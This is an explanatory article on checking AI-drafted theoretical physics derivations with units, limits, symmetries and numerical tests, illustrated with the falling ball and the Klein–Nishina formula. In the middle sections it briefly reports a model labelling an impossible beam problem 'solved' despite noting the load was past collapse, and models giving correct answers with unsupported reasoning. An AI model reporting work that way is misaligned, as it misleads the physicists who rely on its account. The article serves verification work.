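# Checking AI-drafted physics derivations with special cases and limits

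## What a sanity check is and why an AI-drafted derivation needs one

In theoretical physics, a sanity check is a quick test that a correct result must pass and a wrong one may fail. For example, a physicist who has derived a formula for how fast a ball falls through air can set the air resistance to zero and check whether the formula gives the familiar answer for a vacuum. The test takes a minute and uses none of the algebra that led to the formula. Physicists routinely run such tests on their own calculations. The tests matter more now that large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, draft research calculations many pages long, because the person who vouches for the result may not have derived any of it.

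### How one wrong sign spreads

A derivation is a chain of mathematical steps from stated assumptions to a formula. An analytic derivation uses symbols instead of particular numbers, so its formula covers a range of inputs. The chain can be very long. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) takes well over a hundred pages, including appendices, to build a candidate definition of the Standard Model (the accepted theory of the known particles) on a grid of spacetime points. Each step takes the earlier ones as given, so later steps build on any mistake.

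The falling ball shows how this works. Let v be its downward speed, t the time since its release, g the acceleration due to gravity and k the strength of the air resistance, which in this simple model grows in proportion to the speed. Gravity speeds the ball up and the air slows it down, so the rate of change of v is g − kv. From that one line, ordinary calculus gives the speed

v = (g/k)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ)

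and, one step later, the distance fallen

x = gt/k − (g/k²)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ).

If the first line mistakenly has g + kv and every later step is correct, the speed becomes (g/k)(eᵏᵗ − 1) and the distance (g/k²)(eᵏᵗ − 1) − gt/k. Both formulas look as plausible as the correct ones, but they describe a ball that the air pushes downwards, ever faster and without limit.

AI derivations go wrong in the same way on research problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 50 unpublished physics problems to AI agents, meaning language models with access to tools such as code and web search. One agent, built on the model GLM 5.3, got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems on electronic structure, and the error carried through the set. The agent solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without it (26), largely because of those linked problems.

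A lost factor does similar damage. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, tested 39 models on quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. In one published answer, GPT-5.6-Terra chose the right method but took the square of the Higgs particle's mass to be 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v², where λ and v are constants of the theory. The coupling that the problem asked for came out too large by a factor of √2, but the final formula still had the right units and the right dependence on every mass.

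### Special cases, limits and other tests

Four further terms cover most of the tests that physicists use, and the falling ball supplies an example of each.

- A special case is a choice of inputs for which physicists know the answer or can easily find it. At t = 0 the ball has not started to move, so the formula for v must give zero.
- A limiting case is a special case that one reaches by letting a quantity approach a value such as zero or infinity. As k approaches zero the air disappears, and v must approach gt. (Inserting k = 0 directly would mean dividing by zero. For small k, however, 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ is close to kt, and the k cancels.)
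- A consistency condition is a relation, such as a symmetry, that the correct result must obey for all inputs. The ball can never have more energy of motion than gravity has supplied, which here means that v²/2 is at most gx at every moment.
- An independent check is a check whose expected answer played no part in producing the result. The formula predicts a final speed of g/k, and a parachutist's measured final speed is a fair test of that, unless someone chose the value of k to match the same parachutist.

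*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes sanity checks that researchers use. For a system of many interacting particles, a physicist may first set the interaction strength to zero, because the simpler problem has a solution. A formula for how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field has to behave properly as the temperature goes to zero and as it goes to infinity. In any problem, a result is wrong if it adds a length to a time or loses energy from an isolated system.

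When a theory is beyond the reach of present experiments, physicists rely chiefly on consistency checks to decide whether it is right, according to *DualityCert* (2026), a paper on automating these checks. Its main example is Seiberg duality, the claim that two different theories of particles and forces describe the same physics at low energies. The original evidence for that claim consists of consistency checks.

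### What a failure proves, and what a pass proves

Suppose a draft ends in a formula F(x, a), where x stands for the ordinary inputs and a for a quantity that the physicist can set to a convenient value a₀. At that value a textbook or an easier calculation supplies the answer, G(x). If F is right, then F(x, a₀) must equal G(x) for every x. For the ball, x is the time, a is the air resistance k, a₀ is zero and G is gt. (Since this is a limiting case, F has to approach G instead of equalling it outright.)

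When the two sides disagree, the error may be in the formula or in the supposedly known answer. Chandra and colleagues at first marked as wrong several answers from GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent in their test. When consulted again, the experts who had contributed those problems found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the agent had been right in every one of these cases. Researchers at Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had counted as wrong and attributed only 12 to genuine physics errors by the model, according to The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* The tests contained incorrect references and ambiguous definitions, and some graders had rejected correct responses. The ratio comes from flawed set questions, so it should not be applied to research drafts, but it is a good reason to check both sides when a comparison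 fails.

The comparison can also fail because sign and normalisation conventions differ between textbooks. In one problem that Liu and colleagues discuss, the model Kimi K3 derived the expected expression, then multiplied it by a constant, e, to put it in the more usual form. The answer counted as wrong because the problem had fixed the normalisation. A physicist comparing correct formulas from two papers can find the same mismatch.

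Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one, because a wrong formula can still pass. The wrong-sign formula for the falling ball, v = (g/k)(eᵏᵗ − 1), is an example. For small k the bracket is close to kt, so the speed approaches gt, as it should. The formula also gives zero at t = 0, and its units are right. It passes the small-k check because the mistake is in the air-resistance term, which vanishes as k goes to zero. Checking long times reveals the mistake, because a real ball settles to the steady speed g/k, while the speed in the wrong formula grows without limit. The energy condition also reveals it, since the ball would soon have more energy than gravity gave it.

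A wrong formula can pass a special-case check. Suppose F(x, a) is a correct formula that reduces to the known result G(x) at a = a₀. Adding (a − a₀)H(x, a), where H is any well-behaved expression, leaves the result at a = a₀ unchanged because the added term vanishes there. Infinitely many wrong formulas therefore pass the same test as F. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, calls consistency checks "necessary, but not sufficient". How much a pass should raise confidence depends on which mistakes were likely and whether the test could have caught them.

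### Checking the result and checking the steps

All of these tests apply to the finished formula. The alternative is to check each step of the derivation, which shows where an error is and, if every step holds, confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions. But checking each step takes longer as the derivation gets longer, while the zero-resistance test on the ball takes a minute whether the formula came from two lines or two hundred pages.

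The two methods can also give different results for the same piece of work. Liu and colleagues asked models for the central charge (a number that characterises certain two-dimensional quantum theories) of a theory with an adjustable parameter λ. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, but the line just above it simplifies to 2 for every λ. The model's only explanation for the difference was a remark about careful sign tracking that many references confirm. In the special case λ = 1/2, the theory reduces to a free Dirac fermion, for which textbooks give a central charge of 1. The final formula gives this value, while the line above it still gives 2.

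So the result was correct but the derivation was not. Across the 39 models, an average of 7.2 per cent of correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, as judged by another AI model. Several of the strongest models had almost no such cases. This may not matter to someone who needs only the formula, but someone who adapts the steps to a related problem will copy the error too.

Reading has a further weakness when the draft comes from a language model. A reader who cannot recompute everything looks for places where something seems off, but a model writes its wrong steps in the same assured style as its right ones. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes a draft by Claude in which the formula that everything else rested on was wrong. Schwartz has written a textbook on quantum field theory, but he did not see the error right away because the formula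 looked natural. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Chandra and colleagues saw a similar error when agents built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime to a problem in four dimensions. Such a formula has no visible flaw because it is correct for a different problem.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, cite earlier findings that users overestimate the accuracy of answers that come with a model's default explanation, and that human supervisors overlook wrong answers from larger models. Readers also can't rely on the model's own verdict. Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them beyond the load or speed at which the object fails. For one beam, loaded 30 per cent past collapse,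 Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, supplied the requested bending moment anyway and labelled the problem "solved". Newer models did far better, and Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 of the impossible cases it received. Even so, a model generates its verdict in the same way as the rest of its answer, whereas the result of checking the zero-resistance limit doesn't depend on how well the draft reads.

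### What models now draft

People now have to check research-level calculations in this way. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars each. The problems applied known techniques to new cases, and agents working alone had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

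Harder results followed within weeks of one another. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (August 2026), the 4gravitons blogger, a former specialist in scattering amplitudes, named a few calculations that would be a cause for real worry if an AI managed them. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to compute the probability of a particle collision's outcome. One of the calculations was a six-particle amplitude to the ninth level of approximation ("nine loops"), in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. By late September Anthropic had reported a nine-loop calculation by Claude, and the blogger doubted in a later post that it would have been possible six months before. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had taken a significant step towards solving the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem, a famous open question about the mathematics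 behind particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists examined the proof and declared itself satisfied on 10 November.

Two projects from the previous winter used older models, but the people involved have described how they checked the drafts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes a formula for the scattering amplitude of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the human authors verified it before extending the work to gravitons, the particles that carry gravity. Schwartz used text prompts alone to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation of the shape of the debris from electron–positron collisions, and each of the standard cross-checks he told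 it to run turned up mistakes in the equations or the code.

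## Which cases to check, and in what order

One failed test is enough to send a draft back, so it makes sense to start with tests that take seconds and save any that need a new calculation for last. The nine checks below run roughly from quickest to slowest, though part of the order is a matter of taste. The University of Maryland's *Using Units, Limits, and Symmetries*, a set of notes for physics students, also puts units first but takes limits before symmetries.

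The same notes supply a useful second example alongside the falling ball. A rocket leaves the North Pole straight upwards at speed v, rises to a height h and falls back. With R and M for the Earth's radius and mass, G for Newton's gravitational constant and X as shorthand for v²R/(GM), conservation of energy gives

h = RX/(2 − X).

The notes list this formula among seven wrong ones, and the students' task is to rule out as many as they can without deriving anything. Someone who gets a formula from a language model is in much the same position.

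### Checks that need only the formula

To check units, a physicist confirms that every term has the units of the quantity on the left, and that nothing inside an exponential, a logarithm or a cosine has units at all. If [F] stands for the units of a quantity F, then a formula f for that quantity must satisfy

[f] = [F].

In the ball's distance formula, k has units of one over time, so gt/k and g/k² are both lengths and kt is a pure number. A related test is to multiply the inputs by a common factor. In *How to Solve It*, Polya applies it to the diagonal of a box with edges a, b and c, which is √(a² + b² + c²). If the edges become 12a, 12b and 12c, the diagonal must also grow by a factor of 12.

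Checking units catches a lost or extra power of any quantity that has units. One of the seven wrong rocket formulas, vX²/(2 − X), is a speed and so can't be a height. But the check misses a lost pure number, such as 2, π or cos θ, and a wrong power of a dimensionless ratio. Morin (2007), in *Strategies for Solving Problems*, the opening chapter of a mechanics textbook, points out that units alone would allow a factor of (m/M)⁷ in the formula for escape speed, where m is the mass of the escaping body. The check is even weaker in particle physics, because physicists usually choose units in which the speed of light equals 1. Speeds then have no units, so the check can't detect a lost power of a speed.

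A result can have the right units and still be impossible. A probability P, for example, must satisfy

0 ≤ P ≤ 1,

a mass must be a real number, and a collision rate can't be negative. The test consists of putting in a few values from across the allowed range. It costs little more to look at the trend as well, as a checklist from Michigan State University recommends: if gravity plays a part, does the answer change as expected when g changes? Another of the wrong rocket formulas, RX|1 − X|/(2 − X), is a length and never goes negative below escape speed. At X = 1, however, it gives a height of zero, although slower rockets leave the ground.

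These tests catch a sign error only if it is large enough to make a result negative or reverse a trend, and they miss nearly all wrong numerical factors. A failed test can also mean that the input is outside the range where the formula applies. For example, the correct rocket formula gives a negative height when X is greater than 2, because a rocket that fast never comes back.

Exchange symmetry is the last of the checks that need no known answer. If two quantities play the same part in the problem, swapping them must leave the result unchanged or, in some cases, reverse its sign:

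F(a, b) = ±F(b, a).

Swapping two identical photons leaves a scattering amplitude unchanged, while swapping two identical electrons changes its sign. The University of Maryland notes apply the swap test to two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ orbiting each other at a distance a. The orbital frequency can't be √(G(2m₁ + m₂)/a³), because swapping the labels 1 and 2 would change it. The notes also point out that a star bulges equally whichever way it spins, so the bulge can't depend on an odd power of the spin rate.

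Swapping two equivalent quantities can reveal an error in one of two matching terms, but it misses the same error in both. For two orbiting bodies, an angular frequency of √(2G(m₁ + m₂)/a³) is symmetric in the masses but too large by a factor of √2. The check also works only if the quantities are equivalent. If a moving ball hits one at rest, for example, swapping the two masses changes the problem.

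### Cases with a known answer

The next check sends each parameter to zero, to infinity or to equality with another. Course notes from MIT (2017) express the test in one line: as a parameter a approaches a value A,

lim f(a) = what we expect for F when a = A.

Morin advises using such cases because people's intuition about them is much better than their intuition about generic values. His example is a mass m that moves at speed v along a line and bounces elastically off a stationary mass M. The final speeds are

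(m − M)v/(m + M) for m, and 2mv/(m + M) for M.

With equal masses, the moving one stops and the other leaves at speed v, as in pool. If M is much heavier than m, m bounces back at almost its original speed, as it would from a wall. If m is much heavier than M, m carries on almost unaffected and M flies off at about 2v. Most people wouldn't guess that last result, but they can confirm it by imagining the collision as seen from the heavy mass.

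These cases catch missing factors of 2 that a units check can't detect, because the expected value includes its numerical factor. They also catch wrong signs, wrong powers and many wrong starting formulas. They miss errors in terms that vanish in the chosen case, and errors that happen to give the right value there. For example, a draft might give the struck mass a speed of 2Mv/(m + M). For equal masses this gives v, which is correct, but for an enormous M, such as a brick wall, it gives nearly 2v when the speed should be close to zero.

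Switching off the interaction is one such limit, but it deserves its own place because it is available in almost every theory of interacting particles. If λ is the interaction strength,

F(λ → 0) = F for free particles.

Setting the coupling λ to zero tests only the free part of the formula. Every term that contains λ disappears, and those terms are usually the reason for doing the calculation. A scattering amplitude may vanish altogether, in which case the useful comparison is with its lowest-order nonzero term in λ.

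If a formula holds for any number n of particles or dimensions, the smallest number often needs no theory at all:

F(n) at the smallest n = the answer found by hand.

The check is good at catching counting errors. In *Street-Fighting Mathematics*, Mahajan (2008) asks whether the last term in the sum of the first n odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + ..., is 2n + 1 or 2n − 1. It is easy to slip for a general n, but for n = 1 the only term is 1, so the answer is 2n − 1. Reducing the number of dimensions also gives a simpler case to check. When Polya sets the height c of the box to zero, the formula for its diagonal must reduce to the formula for a rectangle's diagonal.

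Checking a formula at one value of n is rarely enough. The number of pairs among n particles is n(n − 1)/2. A draft that has n − 1 instead gives the right answer for one particle (no pairs) and for two (one pair). The error first appears at three particles, where the draft gives two pairs instead of three.

A published formula usually covers only some of the cases that a new one does. In the overlap the two must agree:

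F(new) / F(published) = 1.

The ratio of the two formulas is more informative than their difference. If it varies with the inputs, one of the formulas has an error or the two describe different quantities. If it is a constant other than 1, the cause may be a convention or a lost factor, and you can only tell which by checking the definitions in the two papers. The extra e in Kimi K3's answer and the √2 in GPT-5.6-Terra's would both give constant ratios, although only the √2 was a mistake in the physics. Agreement is weaker evidence if the draft took its starting formula from the same publication, since a mistake there would appear in both formulas.

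### Checks that need a further calculation

Some quantities in a calculation are the physicist's own choice and must drop out of the answer. The falling ball already has one, the height that counts as zero: moving it changes the ball's position but not its speed. If ξ stands for such a choice, a measurable result F must satisfy

∂F/∂ξ = 0.

In particle physics one such choice is the gauge, which selects one of many mathematical descriptions of the same fields. For an amplitude in which a photon enters or leaves, the standard test is to replace the photon's polarisation (the vector that describes the direction of its electric field) with its momentum. The total must then be zero, although the separate contributions usually are not. The test therefore normally exposes a missing contribution or a wrong relative sign, but not a wrong factor multiplying the whole amplitude.

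Another choice is the renormalization scale μ, the energy at which the physicist defines the interaction strength α. An exact result can't depend on μ, but a calculation that stops at α² may still do so by an amount of order α³. Suppose that α changes with μ according to dα/d(ln μ²) = −βα², where β is a constant of the theory. For a process at energy Q, the result must then have the form

F = c₁α + [c₂ + c₁β ln(μ²/Q²)]α².

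If the logarithm had any other coefficient, the α² terms would not cancel in the derivative with respect to μ, so the check catches a wrong coefficient. It does not test the constant c₂, which is often the hardest part to calculate.

The most demanding check compares the formula with a number N computed by a different route:

F(a₁, b₁, …) = N.

The inputs a₁, b₁ and so on should be generic, meaning none is zero, equal to another or otherwise convenient, so that no term drops out. The second route could be a direct numerical solution of the equation the derivation started from. Morin gives a short program that finds the position after three seconds of a mass on a spring, starting from rest at x = 2. The program gives 1.965 with time steps of 0.01 seconds, 1.836 with steps of 0.001 and 1.823 with steps of 0.0001. The exact formula gives 1.822. Someone who ran only the first version would find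 a discrepancy of 8 per cent and might blame a correct formula, so the comparison is meaningful only once reducing the time step barely changes the result.

A numerical check at generic values catches almost every mistake made after the starting equation, provided the mistake's effect is larger than the numerical error. It misses a wrong starting equation if the derivation and the numerical calculation both use it. The check is best left until last because it takes more work and gives little indication of where a mistake is, but there is no reason to wait if a numerical program is already available.

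Sometimes there is a quicker check. The formula for the ball's speed should satisfy dv/dt = g − kv, and substituting it into that equation takes two lines. *Automation and Validation* uses the word "certificate" for a way to verify a result with far less effort than finding it, and lists equation solving as one area where certificates exist.

### Which check catches which error

In the table, "usually" means the check exposes most errors of that type, "sometimes" means it exposes an error only if the error affects the part being tested, and "no" means it hardly ever exposes one. The entries are judgements based on how each check works, since nobody appears to have measured the detection rates.

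| Check | Sign | Factor of 2 or π | Missing term | Wrong power | Wrong convention | Wrong starting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units and scaling | no | no | no | usually | sometimes | sometimes |
| Sign, reality, positivity | sometimes | no | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Exchange symmetry | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | no | sometimes |
| Parameters at zero, infinity or equality | usually | usually | usually | usually | sometimes | usually |
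| Interaction switched off | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | no |
| Smallest number of particles or dimensions | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Published result in the overlap | usually | usually | usually | usually | usually | usually |
| Independence from arbitrary choices | usually | sometimes | usually | sometimes | sometimes | no |
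| Number at a generic point | usually | usually | usually | usually | sometimes | no |

The row for parameters applies when the physicist tries several limits, because a single limit catches far fewer errors. The column for wrong starting formulas matters most for AI drafts, because Schwartz nearly missed an error of this kind. Substituting a generic number is the strongest test of the algebra, but it won't catch a wrong starting formula unless the second calculation has a different starting point. Limits and published results can catch one, because their expected answers come from outside the derivation.

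### Finding the cases in a new problem

Unlike many textbook exercises, a research problem doesn't specify which limits to take. You can find them by listing every parameter and assumption and asking which value of each would make the problem solvable.

Combining the parameters into pure numbers first makes it clear what to make small or large. As Morin explains, a time can be called small only in comparison with another time. A hundredth of a second, for example, is long for an atomic nucleus. For the falling ball, the natural time for comparison is 1/k, so the number to vary is kt. The rocket problem has four inputs (v, R, G and M), but the ratio h/R depends only on X = v²R/(GM). When X is small, the rocket stays so low that gravity hardly changes, and h must approach v²/2g, which equals RX/2. At X = 2 the rocket just escapes, so h must become infinite. Those two cases, together with units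 and the trend, rule out all seven wrong formulas.

Combining the parameters also prevents double counting. The MIT notes consider a particle of mass m, with initial position x₀ and initial velocity v₀, under a force F₀e⁻ᵇᵗ that dies away with time. Its position is

x = x₀ + v₀t + F₀t/(bm) + (F₀/(b²m))(e⁻ᵇᵗ − 1).

The notes include two checks that the particle moves at constant velocity, one as F₀ goes to zero and one as m goes to infinity. But F₀ and m appear in this formula only as the ratio F₀/m, and both limits send that ratio to zero, so passing the second check adds almost nothing to passing the first. For the ball, too, small k and small t test the same thing once the units are right.

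A special case that leaves a function to compare is a better check than one that leaves a single number. A second set of notes, the University of Maryland's *Units, limits, and symmetries*, lists four candidate expressions for sin(θ₁ + θ₂). One wrong candidate is sin θ₁ cos θ₂ − cos θ₁ sin θ₂. When both angles are zero, it gives zero, which is correct. When both angles equal an arbitrary θ, it still gives zero, but the correct result is 2 sin θ cos θ.

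Assumptions can supply cases too. The ball's formula assumes a start from rest. If the draft allows any starting speed u, the formula becomes

v = g/k + (u − g/k)e⁻ᵏᵗ,

and a new solvable case appears. At u = g/k, air resistance exactly balances gravity from the start, so the speed must never change. Anyone can see that without calculus, and the draft with the wrong sign fails at once. The *Problem-Solving Checklist* gives similar advice in general terms: if a problem has only just enough information to be solvable, add some, so that there is more than one way to solve it.

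It helps to ask a language model for a slightly more general result than you need, with every quantity left as a letter. Polya makes this point about students' work, noting that problems "in letters" allow tests that purely numerical problems do not.

The list of assumptions also shows where a comparison would be unfair. Air resistance on a real parachutist grows more nearly as the square of the speed, so the ball's formula may disagree with a recorded jump even if the algebra is correct.

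### Working rules

It is better to write down the expected answer before looking at the draft's, because once the formula is in view, it is easy to find a reason why its limit is right. The note should include the sign, the numerical factor and the conventions, since an expectation as vague as "something like gt" won't reveal a missing factor of 2. The expectation can also be wrong. The University of Maryland notes warn that people sometimes convince themselves that an expression must behave in a way that it need not, and recommend working out every such paradox.

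Check the next term of an expansion as well as the leading one. For small kt the correct speed of the ball is

v = gt − gkt²/2 + …

and the version with the wrong sign gives gt + gkt²/2 + …. The leading terms agree, so only the next term exposes the error. The expected value of that term takes one line: since the ball's speed is roughly gt, the air reduces its acceleration by about kgt, and over a time t that removes kgt²/2 from the speed.

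It is hard to know in advance how many terms to keep. Morin suggests starting with one or two and adding another if everything cancels. In the formula for the distance, keeping only the first power of kt in the exponential gives zero, and adding the next term recovers gt²/2. Another option is to substitute numbers instead of expanding. At kt = 0.01, the ratio v/(gt) should be about 0.995, while the wrong sign gives 1.005. Rounding to the nearest per cent would hide the difference.

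Intermediate results are worth checking too. Polya advises testing the major steps of an argument before the minor ones, because the details don't matter if a major step fails. A physicist can ask the model to state its result at numbered points in the derivation and run the same quick checks on each. If the final formula fails a test, the physicist can test the result halfway through. A failure there puts the error in the first half, and a pass suggests it is in the second. Repeatedly halving the suspect section can locate a faulty step among 200 with about eight tests. This works only if the test applies at every stage and would catch the error wherever it occurred, so the neighbouring steps are worth reading as well.

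### Finding the faulty term

Even without the intermediate steps, the combination of passes and failures can show which term is wrong. Suppose that a draft of the MIT formula has a minus sign in front of its last term:

x = x₀ + v₀t + F₀t/(bm) − (F₀/(b²m))(e⁻ᵇᵗ − 1).

The units are right and the particle starts at x₀. When F₀ = 0 the particle moves at constant velocity, as it should, so the error must be in one of the two terms that contain F₀. At late times the exponential is negligible and the velocity is v₀ + F₀/(bm), which is correct because the force delivers a total impulse of F₀/b. The term F₀t/(bm) is therefore right, since it alone supplies the extra velocity at late times.

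The draft fails the checks at t = 0 and as b goes to zero. At t = 0 it gives a velocity of v₀ + 2F₀/(bm), but the velocity should be v₀ because the force has not yet had time to act. As b goes to zero, the force becomes constant and the last two terms should combine into F₀t²/(2m), but in the draft they grow without limit. Only the last term is still in doubt. Its sign is probably wrong, because at early times it adds to a contribution it should cancel.

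A formula with a missing term can pass some checks and fail others. One of Morin's exercises asks for the volume of a cone with its tip cut off, with height h, base radius b and top radius a. One wrong candidate is (πh/3)(a² + b²). It gives the correct volume of a full cone when a = 0, and it is symmetric in a and b. But when a = b, the shape is a cylinder of volume πa²h, and the candidate gives only two thirds of that. The missing term must therefore be zero when either radius is zero, stay the same when the radii are swapped, and equal πa²h/3 when they are equal. The simplest such term is πhab/3, and adding it gives the correct formula.

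Stopping there would be risky, because the expression (2πh/3)a²b²/(a² + b²) meets the same conditions but, used as the missing term, gives a wrong volume for almost every other shape. The pattern shows what kind of term to look for, but the repair has to come from finding the step in the derivation that lost it. The repaired formula then needs a check that played no part in the repair, because it will pass the old ones by construction. For the cone, a volume computed numerically with a = 1 and b = 2 would do, since the correct formula gives 7πh/3 and the one with the wrong term gives 6.6πh/3.

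## A worked example: planted errors in one formula

The Klein–Nishina formula gives the probability that a photon scatters off an electron. Oskar Klein and Yoshio Nishina derived it in 1928, and physicists still use it to calculate how X-rays and gamma rays pass through matter. It is a good test case because it is long enough that a mistake is easy to miss, physicists know how it must behave at low and high energy, and you can evaluate it with a pocket calculator. The three errors planted in it below are illustrations, not mistakes that a language model made.

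The formula expresses the probability as a cross-section σ, which is the target area that the electron in effect presents to the photon. Counting scattering in all directions,

σ = 2πr²B(x), where

B(x) = [(1 + x)/x²] × [2(1 + x)/(1 + 2x) − ln(1 + 2x)/x] + ln(1 + 2x)/(2x) − (1 + 3x)/(1 + 2x)².

Here x is the photon's energy divided by the electron's rest energy of 511 keV, so x = 0.01 corresponds to an X-ray and x = 1 to a gamma ray. The length r is the classical electron radius, e²/(mc²) = 2.82 × 10⁻¹³ cm, where e and m are the electron's charge and mass and c is the speed of light. B is a pure number that contains all the dependence on energy, and ln is the natural logarithm.

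The lecture notes *Radiative Processes in High Energy Astrophysics* (2012) and Nelms's *Graphs of the Compton Energy-Angle Relationship and the Klein-Nishina Formula* (1953) give the same formula. Nelms puts the quantum corrections that the formula omits at about 1 per cent or less, and cites a measurement of the total cross-section that agreed with the formula to within 1 per cent.

### The low-energy and high-energy limits

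At low energy a photon behaves like an ordinary light wave, so the expected answer needs no quantum mechanics. The wave shakes the electron, and the shaken electron radiates. *Radiative Processes in High Energy Astrophysics* works this out in three steps. A wave with peak electric field E gives the electron an average squared acceleration of e²E²/(2m²). The electron then radiates a power of 2e²/(3c³) times that squared acceleration. Dividing by the power that the wave brings in per unit area, cE²/(8π), gives

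σ = 8πr²/3.

This is Thomson's classical cross-section, 6.65 × 10⁻²⁵ cm². To agree with it, B must approach 4/3 as x goes to zero.

As with the falling ball's small-k limit, the comparison needs a series expansion of each part:

ln(1 + 2x)/x = 2 − 2x + 8x²/3 − 4x³ + …

2(1 + x)/(1 + 2x) = 2 − 2x + 4x² − 8x³ + …

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 4x²/3 − 4x³, and multiplying by (1 + x)/x² turns that into 4/3 − 8x/3. The other two terms in B, ln(1 + 2x)/(2x) and (1 + 3x)/(1 + 2x)², both begin with 1 − x, so they cancel to this order. The result is

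B = 4/3 − 8x/3 + …, or σ = (8πr²/3)(1 − 2x + …).

The first term is Thomson's result. The second can be confirmed from the formula for scattering through a particular angle θ, which physicists integrate to obtain the total:

dσ/dΩ = (r²/2)P²(P + 1/P − sin²θ), with P = 1/(1 + x(1 − cos θ)).

The left-hand side is the cross-section per unit of solid angle, and P is the fraction of its energy that the photon keeps. For small x, to first order, P + 1/P equals 2 and P² equals 1 − 2x(1 − cos θ). The formula therefore becomes Thomson's (r²/2)(1 + cos²θ) multiplied by 1 − 2x(1 − cos θ). When we sum over all directions, the cos θ term in that factor cancels between forward and backward scattering, which leaves 1 − 2x. The argument takes two lines and doesn't use the logarithms in B.

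At high energy, each term in B simplifies. The first square bracket, (1 + x)/x², approaches 1/x and the second approaches 1, so their product approaches 1/x. The next term approaches ln(2x)/(2x), and the last approaches 3x/(4x²), or 3/(4x). Together they give

B ≈ 1/x + ln(2x)/(2x) − 3/(4x) = [ln(2x) + 1/2]/(2x),

so that σ ≈ (πr²/x)(ln 2x + 1/2). *Radiative Processes in High Energy Astrophysics* lists the same two limits.

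### A number at x = 1

At x = 1, ln(1 + 2x) is ln 3, or 1.0986, and the three terms are 0.4694, 0.5493 and −0.4444. They add up to B = 0.5743, so the cross-section is 43 per cent of Thomson's value.

The formula for a particular angle can be used to test this number without repeating the integration that produced B. B is half the integral of P²(P + 1/P − sin²θ) over cos θ from −1 to 1. With x = 1, the integrand equals 2, 0.630, 0.375, 0.344 and 0.370 at cos θ = 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Simpson's rule, which estimates an integral from a few values, gives these weights of 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1. Dividing the weighted sum by 12 gives B ≈ 0.585. With nine equally spaced values, the estimate is 0.575, within 0.2 per cent of the formula's value for B. This check covers the integration and everything after it, but it could miss an error in the formula for a particular angle, because that error would affect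 both numbers.

A published version can be harder to compare by eye. *Compton scattering in particle-in-cell codes* (2020) writes the total as

σ = (πr²/x)[(1 − 2/x − 2/x²) ln(1 + 2x) + 1/2 + 4/x − 1/(2(1 + 2x)²)].

It looks different from 2πr²B, but at x = 1 it gives πr² × 1.1486, which is 2πr² × 0.5743. If a model's draft and a paper arrange the same result differently, substituting a number into both is much quicker than rearranging one into the other.

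### A flipped sign and a lost factor

Suppose a draft has −ln(1 + 2x)/(2x) where it should have a plus sign. The units are unaffected, and the formula looks no stranger than before. But the second term is close to 1 at small x, so reversing its sign lowers B by about 2, from 4/3 to −2/3. A cross-section can't be negative, so a reader can detect the error without knowing Thomson's result. B is also negative at x = 1, where it equals −0.524. The size of the discrepancy at small x also helps to locate the mistake, because reversing the sign of a term equal to 1 lowers the total by 2.

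Now suppose that the sign is correct but the draft starts with πr² instead of 2πr². The cross-section is still positive at every energy and falls as the energy rises, but its low-energy limit is 4πr²/3, half of Thomson's value. Comparing the two limits reveals the error only if the comparison includes the prefactor. Someone who plots σ as a fraction of its own low-energy value will get 0.431 at x = 1 from both the draft and the correct formula, because the factor of 2 cancels.

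The preprint of *Checking the reliability of opacity databases* (Pain and Croset, 2023) contains a real error of this type. Opacity measures how strongly a gas blocks radiation, and scattering by electrons contributes to it. The preprint multiplies B by Thomson's opacity instead of three quarters of it, so the formula tends to 4/3 of Thomson's value at low energy. The expansion on the next line correctly starts from 1. The rest of the calculation uses the expansion, so the missing 3/4 doesn't affect it, but anyone who copied the full formula into a program would get opacities a third too high.

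### An error that passes both leading limits

The third planted error changes a single digit: the last term of B has 1 + 2x on top instead of 1 + 3x. The wrong term simplifies to 1/(1 + 2x), and the change adds

x/(1 + 2x)²

to B. This extra piece vanishes as x goes to zero, so the draft reproduces Thomson's cross-section exactly. At large x it approaches 1/(4x), which is smaller than the leading term, ln(2x)/(2x), by a factor that grows without limit. The draft therefore has the right leading behaviour at both ends, as well as the right units and sign.

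The next term in either limit reveals the error. At small x the draft gives 4/3 − 5x/3 instead of 4/3 − 8x/3. At large x it gives [ln(2x) + 1]/(2x), but the constant should be 1/2, not 1. Evaluating B at x = 1 also reveals the error. The extra piece there is 1/9, so the draft gives 0.685 instead of 0.574, about 19 per cent too high. Even the rough five-point estimate of 0.585 is accurate enough to rule out 0.685.

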